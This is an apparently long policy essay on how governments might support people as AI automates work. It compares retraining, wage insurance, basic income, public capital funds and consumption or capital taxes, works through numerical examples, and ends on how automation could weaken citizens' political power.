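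Anthropic treats a temporary shock and a lasting fall in the demand for labour as "different problems", and warns that some remedies for the first could make the second worse. A measure that pays people for having, or having had, a job ties income more closely to employment when a society may need to loosen that tie. The company therefore expects to phase out some measures from the first two tiers if conditions approach those of the third.

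The framework is not entirely consistent with its own warning. Its third tier includes larger and longer-lasting wage insurance, which pays only people who have found another job. This makes sense if a fifth of workers are unemployed and the rest are still in demand, but it would not help someone no employer wanted to hire. Most of the third tier is a plan for a very severe transition, and the end state appears mainly as a list of ideas to study.

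### Five instruments without jobs

One way to sort such policies is by what each assumes about future jobs and which parts of it would still work if there were none. Suppose an accountant earning $60,000 loses her job to AI. During the transition, she finds another after six months at $40,000. Under full automation, in the worst case, nobody hires her again.

| Instrument | If she finds a job at $40,000 | If nobody hires her again |
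|---|---|---|
| Retraining | May lead to that job or a better one | A skill that nobody will pay for |
| Wage insurance: half the lost pay for two years | $20,000 in total | Nothing |
| Unemployment benefit: half of past pay for 26 weeks | $15,000 in total | $15,000 in total |
| Tax credit for her old employer | Might have kept her on in a new role | Might have delayed her dismissal |
| Capital account: $50,000 earning 5 per cent | $2,500 a year | $2,500 a year |

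Retraining depends on people learning the remaining tasks before machines do. Even in past transitions, many workers could not move to the tasks that remained. A decade after telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in worse-paid occupations or to have stopped working, according to research that Dynan and colleagues cite. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that moving to other occupations makes up for only 20 per cent of the wages workers lose to automation. The best retraining programmes, which screen applicants, teach skills that local employers need and support people through the change, have raised earnings substantially and for years. But a study of American workers displaced by foreign trade found that the annual gain from retraining and related support faded over a decade. Its author suspects this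 happened because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. Faster change would make new skills obsolete even sooner, which favours short courses that people can repeat.

Wage insurance is designed for workers who can find another job and whose worst losses are temporary. An American programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. It raised employment and earnings in the short run, although Anthropic notes that Canadian and German trials of similar schemes were less encouraging. If full automation pushed the accountant's wage down to $9,000, the scheme would pay her an extra $25,500 a year for two years and then leave her with only the $9,000. Extending it for life would help her, but somebody who had always earned $9,000 would get nothing for doing the same job.

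Unemployment benefit tied to past pay is designed for workers who are between jobs. It helps them pay the rent while they look for a job that suits them, and the time limit gives them a reason to look. People search harder as their benefits run out, according to research cited by Dynan and colleagues. If there are no jobs to find, the time limit only makes people poorer. Linking payments to past wages also becomes harder to defend over time. A former lawyer would receive several times as much as a former cleaner even when neither had worked for a decade, and someone who left school too late to have a job would receive nothing. Anthropic's common floor solves this problem, but without the requirement to look for work, a permanent floor for everyone out of work comes close to a basic income.

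A tax credit for retaining staff can be good value if it gives a firm time to find different roles for people who could soon be useful in them and whom it would otherwise dismiss. If machines can do every role, the credit pays firms to keep people who add little, and the state would do better to send the money to those people directly. The credit would also reach only people who were employed when automation arrived, and would leave their employers in control of their income. Start-ups with no staff to retain would undercut participating firms unless the credit covered the whole cost of keeping staff.

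Capital accounts depend least on whether people have jobs. An account earns the same return whether or not its owner works, and it may earn more if income shifts from labour to capital. The drawback is that the balances are small. A deposit of $1,000 at birth, growing by 5 per cent a year after inflation, is worth about $2,400 at 18. A person needs $200,000 to receive $10,000 a year at that rate of return.

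The two kinds of policy also conflict over how the accounts should be used. Anthropic would let people withdraw money for retraining or relocation, which makes sense if they can then get a good job. But a worker could spend her account training for an occupation that machines soon took over, and reach full automation with neither a wage nor any capital. A government preparing for full automation would fund the training separately and lock at least part of the account.

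### Who should stop working first

Korinek and Juelfs ask how a benevolent planner would share out work and income as machines produced more and labour became less valuable. They find that she would phase out work gradually, starting with people who have low productivity and low job satisfaction, because they give up least by stopping.

A simple version of the argument has the planner share output equally and apply the rule that a person should work if

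(what she produces ÷ average consumption) + enjoyment of the job > value of her free time

The rule divides by average consumption because another £1,000 matters less to people who are already rich. Suppose free time is worth 0.4 to everyone, and machines raise average consumption while each person keeps producing the same amount. The table shows the left-hand side of the rule.

| Worker | Consumption of £30,000 | £60,000 | £300,000 |
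|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: produces £60,000, no enjoyment | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cleaner: produces £15,000, no enjoyment | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gardener: produces £15,000, enjoyment of 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Potter: produces £15,000, enjoyment of 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

At first everyone works. When consumption doubles, the cleaner stops working. When it reaches £300,000, the engineer and the gardener stop too, and only the potter still works, for pleasure. If what people produced had risen in step with consumption, as it broadly did over the past two centuries, none of the numbers would have changed and nobody would have stopped. So the planner's advice depends on which situation she is in.

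Many welfare systems do the opposite, and require the people who can earn least to work or look for work in return for benefits. There is an argument for this while society needs their output, because it keeps benefits affordable for other taxpayers. Once machines produce most of what people consume, the requirement forces the cleaner to do a job she dislikes for output that hardly anyone would miss. Anthropic's payments for basic needs still require young people to document a search for work, which is reasonable at 10 per cent unemployment but would be pointless if there were no jobs to find.

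A real government can't see how much people enjoy their jobs, so it could not draw up the planner's list. It could pay everyone an income and let them decide whether to work. Those who disliked their work and earned little would then tend to leave first. Automation will not displace workers in the planner's order. In the extreme scenario for 2030, machines displace office workers and professionals, some of whom are productive and like their work, while demand for people to do physical work rises. The planner might then want cleaners to work more, at least until robots could clean.

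Korinek and Juelfs argue, however, that the state may have good reason to encourage work even when its output is worth little, if work also creates friendships or political stability or if people underestimate how much it does for them. They suspect that in the long run society would do better to provide these benefits in other ways.

### Policies for more than one future

The federal government's finances would also depend on who received the gains. Dynan and colleagues examine four scenarios for the next 30 years. In the mildest, AI makes everyone richer by the same proportion, and federal debt ends up 39 per cent of GDP lower than official projections imply. In the second, all the gains go to the richest fifth of households. In the third, job losses affect about 3 million people at any one time, though new kinds of job keep appearing. For this scenario, they consider the familiar remedies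 of unemployment benefit, wage insurance and training.

In the last scenario, AI raises GDP by 35 per cent after three decades, but many of the lost jobs never come back and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt falls by 49 per cent of GDP. The United States taxes capital more lightly than labour, so debt would have fallen by 94 per cent of GDP if the rich had received part of the gains as wages. Dynan and colleagues still consider the earlier remedies and add others that do not depend on finding everyone a private-sector job, including public employment, a basic income, higher taxes on capital and public ownership of shares.

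Unemployment in this scenario is only 2 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. Another 4 per cent of adults have left the labour force, so the unemployment rate excludes them. If the rate started at 5 per cent, it would reach 7, well below the 10 per cent at which Anthropic's second tier begins. Income could therefore shift permanently from labour to capital without triggering a plan that relied on unemployment alone. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, wages and labour's share of income, which are the measures that would matter in this scenario.

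*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies by whether they would support people's welfare, preserve their agency and democratic power, be feasible to introduce, and remain useful across different scenarios. Wage insurance does worse than a capital account on the last criterion, because it only helps people who can still find work. Agency and democratic power need their own criterion because two policies can pay the same income but leave people with very different amounts of power, for example if one gives them property and the other gives them a payment that a minister can cancel.

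*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, considers 24 policies under conditions ranging from a mild shock to an economy without labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which people with low earnings receive money from the tax authority instead of paying it. The recommendation comes from an evaluation by multiple AI agents, so it is closer to a panel of opinions than to a test of the policies.

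A negative income tax is useful when nobody knows what is coming, because the payment adjusts to what a person earns, and no official has to decide whether she is between jobs or permanently redundant. Suppose it guarantees $15,000 and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. An accountant who finds a job at $40,000 receives nothing. If her wage falls to $9,000, she receives $10,500, and if she has no wage, she receives $15,000. But a government that relied on taxing wages would run out of money just as everyone qualified, so the scheme survives full automation only if the tax system changes too.

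### Slowing or steering automation

A government could also try to change the transition itself. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Most of the policies discussed so far are buffers, which reduce the harm to workers without changing its cause.

The speed of automation matters because occupations can shrink through retirement, without dismissals. If people spend 40 years in an occupation and their ages are evenly spread, about a quarter retire every ten years. Automation that cut the number of jobs by a quarter over a decade would force nobody out, though young people would have to start in other occupations. If the same cut happened in one year, most of the workers whose jobs were cut would be looking for work at the same time. Slower automation can also protect wages, which in Korinek and Suh's model collapse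 if machines take over the remaining tasks too quickly.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why firms might automate so fast that they reduce their own combined profits. Suppose a firm can save £5,000 a year by replacing a worker with a machine. The worker then spends less, which reduces profits across all firms by £8,000, but this firm loses only £80 of that. It therefore replaces her, and firms as a group are £3,000 worse off. A tax on the replacement equal to the £7,920 lost by other firms would make the firm take the whole loss into account. In the paper's model, such a tax is the only policy that fully corrects the problem, while retraining workers or giving them company shares corrects part of it. A basic income doesn't correct it, because it pays the same however many people a firm dismisses. Nor does a tax on profits, because the more profitable choice remains more profitable after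 tax.

The argument applies to the transition, because it depends on wages paying for much of what firms sell. Once wages are a tiny fraction of all spending, dismissing one more worker hardly affects any firm's sales, and a tax on automation would mainly keep people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply.

Steering means encouraging machines that make workers more useful over machines that replace them. Anthropic notes that firms can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or to do more with the people they have. It cites economic theory in favour of steering or sequencing a technology when governments have only imperfect ways of compensating those who lose. It would support government action on the pace of displacement only if the rules applied to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the rest. Similarly, a country that slowed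 down alone would import what others made more cheaply.

In the extreme scenario, delaying automation would postpone much of a 32 per cent increase in GDP, some of which might pay for better medicine or higher pensions. Delay is worth that cost if people use the time to change occupation, or the government uses it to set up ways of paying those who can't. A delay that only postponed the same collapse in wages by five years would give workers five more years of pay but no better prospects.

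### Whether to plan for the end state yet

One objection is that preparing for full automation now is premature. Employment figures show no general loss of jobs, full automation may be decades away or never come, and a government that prepared for it would have less money for people who need help now. Waiting would also let governments design their response around what happened. Dynan and colleagues take this argument seriously but point to the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s, when much of the policy debate came only after the damage to workers and their towns had become entrenched.

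How much this objection matters depends on what the preparation costs. Replacing the whole welfare system now would be reckless, but fixing the computers that pay benefits would be reasonable. Many American states took months to carry out emergency benefit extensions during the pandemic, and a faster system would also help in an ordinary recession. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small versions of several policies, such as help for displaced workers and public purchases of shares, so that the government could expand them quickly. The government could also pass laws in advance that start a policy if labour's or capital's share of income crosses a threshold. They have not estimated the costs but think they might be modest. The case for starting early is clearest for capital accounts, because their value comes from years of growth.

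Another objection is that the end state cannot be planned separately, because choices made during the transition will already have settled it. People who reach full automation without savings will depend on whatever the state gives them. The proposals for universal redistribution that Ho (2026) classifies in *Controlling the capital after AGI* respond to this problem. Those who own the machines may by then be rich enough to block a change in the rules. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for proof of such a shift could rule out some policies. Workers would also have less leverage as firms needed them less.

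Existing programmes suggest that this lock-in is real but uneven. American pensions have strong political protection because nearly everyone contributes to them through work and regards the benefits as earned. By contrast, Congress let its help for workers displaced by trade lapse 60 years after creating it in 1962. A job-based scheme for a few thousand accountants would probably be easy to end, but one that covered half the workforce would have millions of defenders, including many who thought they had earned more than their neighbours. This is a reason to put an end date on wage insurance and retention credits from the start, and to give people ownership or a common floor before they need it. The objection therefore supports planning earlier, and it weakens the case for waiting more than it weakens the distinction between the two problems.

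The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can tell at the time which situation they are in. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that today's muted effects on employment fit two readings, one in which AI will change little and one in which an extreme scenario has barely begun. Their scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027. A recession would make the situations even harder to tell apart, because up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*. A permanent loss of work could look like an ordinary downturn, and a government might spend years extending unemployment benefits to people whose jobs were not coming back.

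Wages may be a better signal than unemployment, and Imas expects them to change first. The most informative wages are probably those in the occupations that displaced workers move into. In the extreme scenario, the pay of electricians and builders rises by about a third relative to a world without AI, because their work is still scarce. If office jobs disappeared and electricians' pay fell as well, retraining office workers as electricians would be the wrong response. But this signal could come late. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages rose steeply shortly before they collapsed, so rising pay for electricians would not guarantee that somebody starting a four-year apprenticeship would be well paid at the end of it.

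Governments can partly avoid having to judge whether the economy is still in transition by choosing policies that work either way. A negative income tax adjusts to what each person earns, and a capital account pays out in both situations. Retraining and wage insurance still require that judgment, because their value depends on how long the next job will last. Governments should offer them while people are still finding work, but can keep the courses short and avoid making anyone's basic income depend on completing one.

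## Income without wages: taxes, transfers and ownership

Once wages have disappeared and nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, everyone else will need a share of it. The state could tax the owners and hand out the money, or it could make everybody an owner. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that it is not enough for economists to say that technological progress can make everybody better off. They think economists must also explain how, which generally involves redistribution.

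### How much people would need

Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of output and then disappear. To go on paying every former worker the old average wage, the state needs

share of output needed = 60% ÷ (new output ÷ old output)

Paying former workers their old wages would take 60 per cent of output if output stays the same, 30 per cent if it doubles and 6 per cent if it grows tenfold. Preserving their old share of output would take 60 per cent however rich the country becomes, because the payments would have to rise in step with output. Paying everyone, including children and pensioners, costs more. If half the population used to work, giving everyone the old average wage would take 60 per cent of output after it doubles, or 12 per cent after tenfold growth.

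The economist Alex Tabarrok uses a more demanding benchmark in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). He asks how large a transfer would give workers as much as they would have earned in an economy without AI that grew by 2 per cent a year. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, output after ten years is more than twice what it would have been, and labour's share can fall from 60 to 28 per cent before workers as a group lose anything. In his techno-optimistic scenario, the share falls further, to 22.9 per cent, and a transfer of 5.3 per cent of GDP makes up the difference. In a pessimistic scenario, where growth is 2.1 per cent and labour's share falls to 56.6 per cent, the transfer is 2.7 per cent of GDP.

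People still earn wages in all of these scenarios. If labour's share fell to zero, the same benchmark would require much larger transfers:

| Growth with AI | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 60% of output | 60% | 60% |
| 5% a year | 45% | 34% | 25% |
| 10% a year | 28% | 13% | 6% |

So Tabarrok's argument works for full automation if growth is fast and has continued for a few decades. It is much weaker in the first years, when people would already have lost their wages but most of the growth would not yet have happened.

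Compensating particular groups can also cost more than the totals imply. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the pay of cognitive occupations in their extreme scenario for 2030 would cost about 9 per cent of GDP, and they know of no precedent for compensation on this scale in response to technological change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, replies that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and that Britain paid slave owners roughly 5 per cent of GDP after abolition. Both sums are smaller and neither was a permanent commitment, but the British case shows that a government can raise a large sum to compensate people with enough influence.

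### Who owns the capital now

If ownership stayed as it is, most people would receive very little. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues give coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies, and they report that ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated. They take these figures from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay that has shaped much of the recent debate.

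According to the essay, the wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half of the country owns 1 per cent. If all income came from shares distributed in this way and averaged $100,000 a person, the top 1 per cent would receive an average of $5.4 million each and the poorer half $2,000. Even after tenfold growth, the poorer half would average only $20,000, and many of them would get nothing, since 42 per cent of Americans own no shares. Poorer people hold most of their wealth in their homes, and Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making computers or robots.

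Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after that. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when rich people invested in more machines, the machines needed workers, so wages rose and the return on capital fell. Under full automation this correction disappears. If one family earns 10 per cent on its capital and reinvests four-fifths of the income, while another earns 7 per cent and reinvests half, the first family's fortune grows more than eight times as much over 50 years. Large investors already have access to firms that small savers can't buy into, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. New entrepreneurs' fortunes have regularly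 overtaken old ones, but under full automation machines would do the entrepreneurs' work too.

### A basic income and what pays for it

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues find that an equal payment does not by itself change the variance of incomes, so a UBI's effect on inequality depends on its source of funding.

In a hypothetical economy of ten people, one owns all the capital and receives £910,000 a year, while the other nine earn wages of £10,000 each. A basic income of £10,000 for each person costs £100,000. If a tax on capital income funds it, the owner ends up with £820,000 and everyone else with £20,000. If the money has to come from wages, even a tax of 100 per cent raises only £90,000, or £9,000 for each of the ten people. The nine workers would be £1,000 worse off, and the owner would gain £9,000. A basic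 income financed from wages can work while most people earn good wages, but as labour's share of income shrinks, it increasingly just moves money between workers.

Payments must also keep up with growth. If average income is £20,000 and grows by 10 per cent a year, a fixed payment of £10,000 falls from half of average income to 19 per cent after ten years and 3 per cent after thirty. Raising it with prices would protect what it buys, but it would still fall behind the incomes of people who own capital. American pensions already rise with prices instead of wages once people retire. In the mildest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, faster growth cuts federal debt relative to GDP by 39 percentage points, about 30 of them because spending falls behind the economy. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a basic income has to rise with total capital income to limit inequality permanently, and they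 expect owners of capital to lobby for a slower rise.

Basic-income trials can answer only some of the questions about such a system, and no country has yet introduced a permanent universal basic income. Growiec and colleagues summarise the evidence, including recent experiments in Germany and Finland, as generally finding limited effects on how much people work and improvements in wellbeing and income security. This is good evidence that a modest unconditional payment would not lead people to abandon their jobs. But participants lived in economies with jobs, so they could add wages to the payment, and they knew they might need work when it ended. The money came from outside the group, so the trials did not test whether owners would accept the taxes, and payments to a few thousand people could hardly affect a country's rents. The finding that people keep working also matters much less when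 nobody needs their work.

### A share in ownership

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone a share in the ownership of productive capital, and so in its returns. If the whole population owned 30 per cent of the capital stock in equal parts, payments would rise with capital income, and parliament would not have to vote for each increase. Growiec and colleagues also prefer UBC because it changes who owns the capital. A tax leaves the capital with a few owners, who have a reason every year to hide their income or move it abroad.

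In this analysis, people must not be able to buy or sell shares. Someone who sold theirs to pay a debt would then have no income, while buyers would accumulate more and more shares, and the original inequality would return. Capital accounts like Anthropic's would not meet this condition, because people could spend them on retraining.

One way to organise this is a sovereign wealth fund, which holds investments on behalf of a whole country. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. They would pay in shares, creating a fund that Sanders estimates at roughly $7 trillion (The Next Web, 2026). In a survey that month, about seven in ten Americans supported such a transfer (Fortune, 2026). *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Sanders's Senate office, notes that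 OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves proposed public funds with stakes in AI, though neither proposal it quotes mentions a stake of half the company.

At a return of 5 per cent, a $7 trillion fund would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and Prospect uses this figure to question whether any such fund could compensate them. Replacing all of those wages at the same return would take $240 trillion, so the fund would have to grow 34-fold. It could grow that much if AI transformed the economy, which is also when people would need the money most. If AI had less effect than expected, the fund would pay little, but most people would still have wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood value public shareholdings for this reason, as insurance against uncertainty about how much AI will change the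 economy.

A fund must also own the assets that earn the income. If income goes to the owners of hardware, as in Growiec and colleagues' model, a half stake in an AI company that rents its chips could be worth little. The public would then do better with a share of data centres, robot factories and power plants.

In theory, a one-time levy on existing capital does not discourage investment, because the capital already exists. But this works only if investors believe the government will never repeat the levy, and a government that has taken half of the most successful companies may struggle to convince them. Growiec and colleagues describe another proposal, which would base each firm's contribution on its domestic sales so that it could not avoid paying by moving its factories abroad.

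### Which taxes last

Taxes on wages stop working first. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that they could ever raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax reduces their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when labour's share is 60 per cent, 26 per cent when it is 30 per cent, and about 1 per cent when it is 1 per cent. The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) argues that, because the economy keeps growing, tax revenue would fall below today's level only if labour's share fell sharply. This is a fair point about the transition, but no rate of growth would help once the share was close to zero.

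During the transition, governments can help workers by taxing them less. Tabarrok calculates that when labour's share is 45 per cent, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption saves workers 55 cents, because the owners of capital pay more than half of a consumption tax. As labour's share falls, workers save more on each dollar moved, but there is less wage tax to move. American payroll taxes are about 6 per cent of GDP, or a tenth of wages. Replacing them with a consumption tax would be worth about 2.5 per cent of GDP to workers at a labour share of 45 per cent, but only 0.5 per cent at a share of 5 per cent.

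Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxes on consumption as the main source of revenue once labour has lost its importance but people still do most of the consuming. A steady consumption tax does not penalise saving. If the tax doubles the price of everything, a woman with £1 million can buy half as much as she could without it, whether she spends the money now or invests it for 30 years. A tax on the return to capital gives people less reason to invest, because somebody who spends at once pays none of it. At a return of 5 per cent a year, £1 grows to £4.32 in 30 years, but to only £2.10 if the state takes half the return each year, so the saver can buy about half as much.

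In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model of an economy without labour, a government could raise the consumption tax almost without limit and share out the proceeds until everyone consumed nearly the same amount. In practice, people would evade the tax or make things at home instead of buying them. When this limits how high the consumption tax can go, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the return to capital, even though it slows investment.

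Korinek and Lockwood sort the popular proposals for AI taxes in the same way. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, suits this stage if it applies only to final use. A family that pays for an AI companion would pay the tax, but a hospital that used AI to read scans would not. Taxes on chips or robots are taxes on capital and discourage investment, so they mostly keep these for later.

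Growiec and colleagues instead find that a tax on capital reduces inequality more than a tax on consumption, because it applies only to the most unequally distributed income. A tax on AI use can do even more at first, since few people own AI companies, but its base later shrinks. A 30 per cent tax on AI software's earnings raises 4.5 per cent of national income if those earnings make up 15 per cent of it, but only 0.3 per cent if their share falls to 1 per cent. A 30 per cent tax on capital income raises 12 per cent of national income when capital's share is 40 per cent, and almost 30 per cent when nearly all income goes to capital.

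The two papers disagree mainly because Growiec and colleagues compare people's incomes after tax and leave out most of the effect on saving, which is central to Korinek and Lockwood's case. In practice, the revenue from a consumption tax depends on whether owners ever spend their money. A billionaire who receives £1 billion a year and consumes £10 million of it pays £10 million under a 100 per cent consumption tax, or 1 per cent of his income. The state taxes the rest only when he or his heirs spend it, so it collects nothing on money they reinvest for ever.

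Korinek and Lockwood's final stage deals with that case. AI systems, or owners who already have all they want, put nearly all output into more machines, so a consumption tax reaches very little of it. The government then has to tax the capital directly, but taxing more now leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year, and is charged on the capital including that year's growth. Under another common assumption about how people value future consumption, the best rate is about 11 per cent if the capital would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year.

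On £100 billion of capital, a harvest of 4 per cent pays people £4.8 billion in the first year and lets the capital grow by about 15 per cent a year. A harvest of 11 per cent pays £13.2 billion and cuts growth to about 7 per cent. The lower rate pays more per year only after 14 years. For people with no wages and no savings, the higher payments in those 14 years could matter more than the growth that follows.

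### The argument over taxing capital

Trammell and Patel argue that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on the income from it, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones. People care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, so taxing inheritances would do less to discourage saving. They accept that taxing capital would slow growth more under full automation than it does today, because growth would then come from accumulating machines.

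In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as people still worked for wages. If the state takes half of the return on savings, savers who insist on 4 per cent after tax will need 8 per cent before it. Firms then buy less equipment, and workers with less equipment earn less. In an economy where equipment earns a third of income, and ignoring wear and tear, doubling the required return cuts the amount of equipment by about 65 per cent and wages by 29 per cent. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be about 12 per cent worse off than before the tax.

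The objection depends on wages still being a large part of income. When they are a tiny part, people lose little if a tax lowers them and can gain a great deal from the revenue. The same capital tax could therefore make most people poorer if a government introduced it during the transition, but fund their main source of income afterwards. This calculation assumes that savers would rather stop investing than accept a lower return.

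Albrecht also doubts that labour's share would fall to zero. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want another 3 per cent for waiting, new machines have to return more than 33 per cent a year to attract investment. Unless returns stay that high however many machines there already are, investment stops at some point, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent. A labour share of 20 per cent could still support most people in a very rich economy, if ordinary workers received it, but Forethought notes that a share that stayed below 5 per cent would leave influence and inheritance much as they would be with no wages.

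Other critics question whether wealth inequality matters if everyone has plenty. *Dos Capital*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the view that only inequality in consumption matters, so a consumption tax would be enough. Mowshowitz would be content with a thousand times his present wealth even if other people owned galaxies, and he thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. He mainly objects that Trammell and Patel assume human property rights would survive at all alongside machines far more capable than people.

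In a note added after publication, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would be efficient in an economy that ran on capital alone. They still want to spread ownership, because if a few people owned everything, they would also hold the power that came with it. The case for redistributing capital itself is therefore largely political, and the consumption tax is the better choice for someone concerned only with whether people can live well.

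### Whether the money would be there

People cannot consume all of a country's output, because some of it has to replace old machines and build new ones. In a steadily growing economy,

share of output reinvested = (capital ÷ annual output) × (rate of wear + growth rate)

If capital is worth one and a half years of output and its total value grows by 10 per cent a year, reinvestment takes 30 per cent of output when existing capital loses 10 per cent of its value a year. If existing capital loses 30 per cent a year, as Trammell and Patel report for graphics chips, reinvestment takes 60 per cent, leaving 40 per cent for all private and public consumption. A transfer of 5.3 per cent of output is still easy to pay for. But the 28 per cent that people without wages would need after ten years of rapid growth would take 70 per cent of what is left for consumption, leaving 12 per cent of output for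 hospitals, defence and the owners' own spending. Slower investment would allow more consumption now but reduce it later.

An AI company could evade a tax on AI services by setting an artificially low price for them. Growiec and colleagues think this is easier than disguising the rent on physical equipment. They discuss two alternatives that are harder to avoid. A government could tax electricity, which is already metered, or sell permits to build robots and compute, so that owners paid before the machines existed.

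Moving capital abroad would become easier. At a return of 5 per cent a year, an owner who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 100 per cent it takes a year. Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce, and some might operate in international waters or in space. Today a tax haven stays small because it has few people, and larger countries can put pressure on it. The United States ended Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments from America. A fully automated tax haven could attract enough capital to outgrow the countries that tried to put pressure on it.

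This favours taxes on things that stay where they are. Customers rarely move to avoid a sales tax, and nobody can take land abroad. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing land, radio spectrum and monopoly profits heavily, because these are rents, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep an asset in use. But natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income worldwide. Even if a government taxed away all of this income, the revenue would cover the wage bill from before automation only after output had grown twelvefold.

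Land could earn much more if it became scarce, but people without wages would then have to pay higher rents. If people spend a fifth of the old wage on land, mostly through their rent, and land rises in price as fast as output grows,

share of output needed = 60% × (0.8 ÷ growth in output + 0.2)

Tenfold growth then reduces the cost of the old standard of living to 17 per cent of output instead of 6, and that share can never fall below 12 per cent. A tax on land would recover much of the difference from the landowners who gained. Without one, part of any basic income would go to landlords. People might also move to cheaper land, since someone who no longer commutes has less reason to live near a city. At current prices, the money for a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

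### Countries that own little

All of these policies require the government to have power over the machines or their owners. For example, a country might have an output of £100 billion, of which £60 billion goes to wages and £40 billion to capital. If foreigners own 80 per cent of the capital, residents receive £68 billion. If automation then doubles output to £200 billion and eliminates wages, foreign owners receive £160 billion and residents' income falls to £40 billion.

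Growiec and colleagues point out that such outflows can reduce measured inequality within the country, because the richest beneficiaries live elsewhere. A 30 per cent tax on all capital income would collect £48 billion from the foreign owners and raise residents' total income to £88 billion, more than they had before. But the tax would work only if the owners kept their machines in the country, and they would have little reason to do so if it had few customers and no special resources.

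A country is in a worse position if the machines were never there. Its government can tax purchases of AI services that run in foreign data centres, but residents pay that tax out of whatever income they have. The tax can move money from richer residents to poorer ones, but it cannot replace the wages that workers used to earn from exports such as clothes or call-centre services.

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once production no longer needs workers, so that countries' relative incomes would be roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Oil has attracted data centres to Gulf states, but few countries have a comparable way to attract investment. Foreigners also own many of the natural resources of poorer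 countries, including about half of South Africa's.

A poor country could buy foreign shares while its people still earned wages. If average income is $3,000 a year and the country saves 5 per cent of it in a fund that returns 10 per cent a year, each person's share is worth about $8,600 after 20 years and pays about $860 a year. That would help, but it would replace less than a third of the lost income, and wages may disappear in less than 20 years.

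The rest would have to come from abroad. If a billion people in rich countries had an average income of $40,000, paying four billion people elsewhere $3,000 each would take 30 per cent of the rich countries' income. If that income grew tenfold, the same payments would take 3 per cent, but the recipients would have no vote in the countries paying them. Growiec and colleagues cite the argument that a world without work would need a globally administered basic income. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become more valuable, but that hoping for it is even more utopian than hoping for a global tax on capital.

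## Political power when workers can no longer withhold labour

A government that pays everyone an income this year could stop next year. As long as production needs workers, they can strike in response, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to listen. Several writers argue that full automation would remove this protection and so endanger the transfers and ownership schemes that people would then live on.

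The argument that full automation would weaken people's political power has three premises. First, governments and owners share wealth partly because they need other people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Second, full automation ends that need. Third, rights erode when the people who hold them cannot penalize those who violate them.

### Why machines might weaken citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because neither has ever been able to run without people. The effect of this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. A government that wants productive workers has to educate children. It also has to avoid harming the population from which it recruits soldiers and police, because these recruits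 could overthrow it or refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas obedient machines would not.

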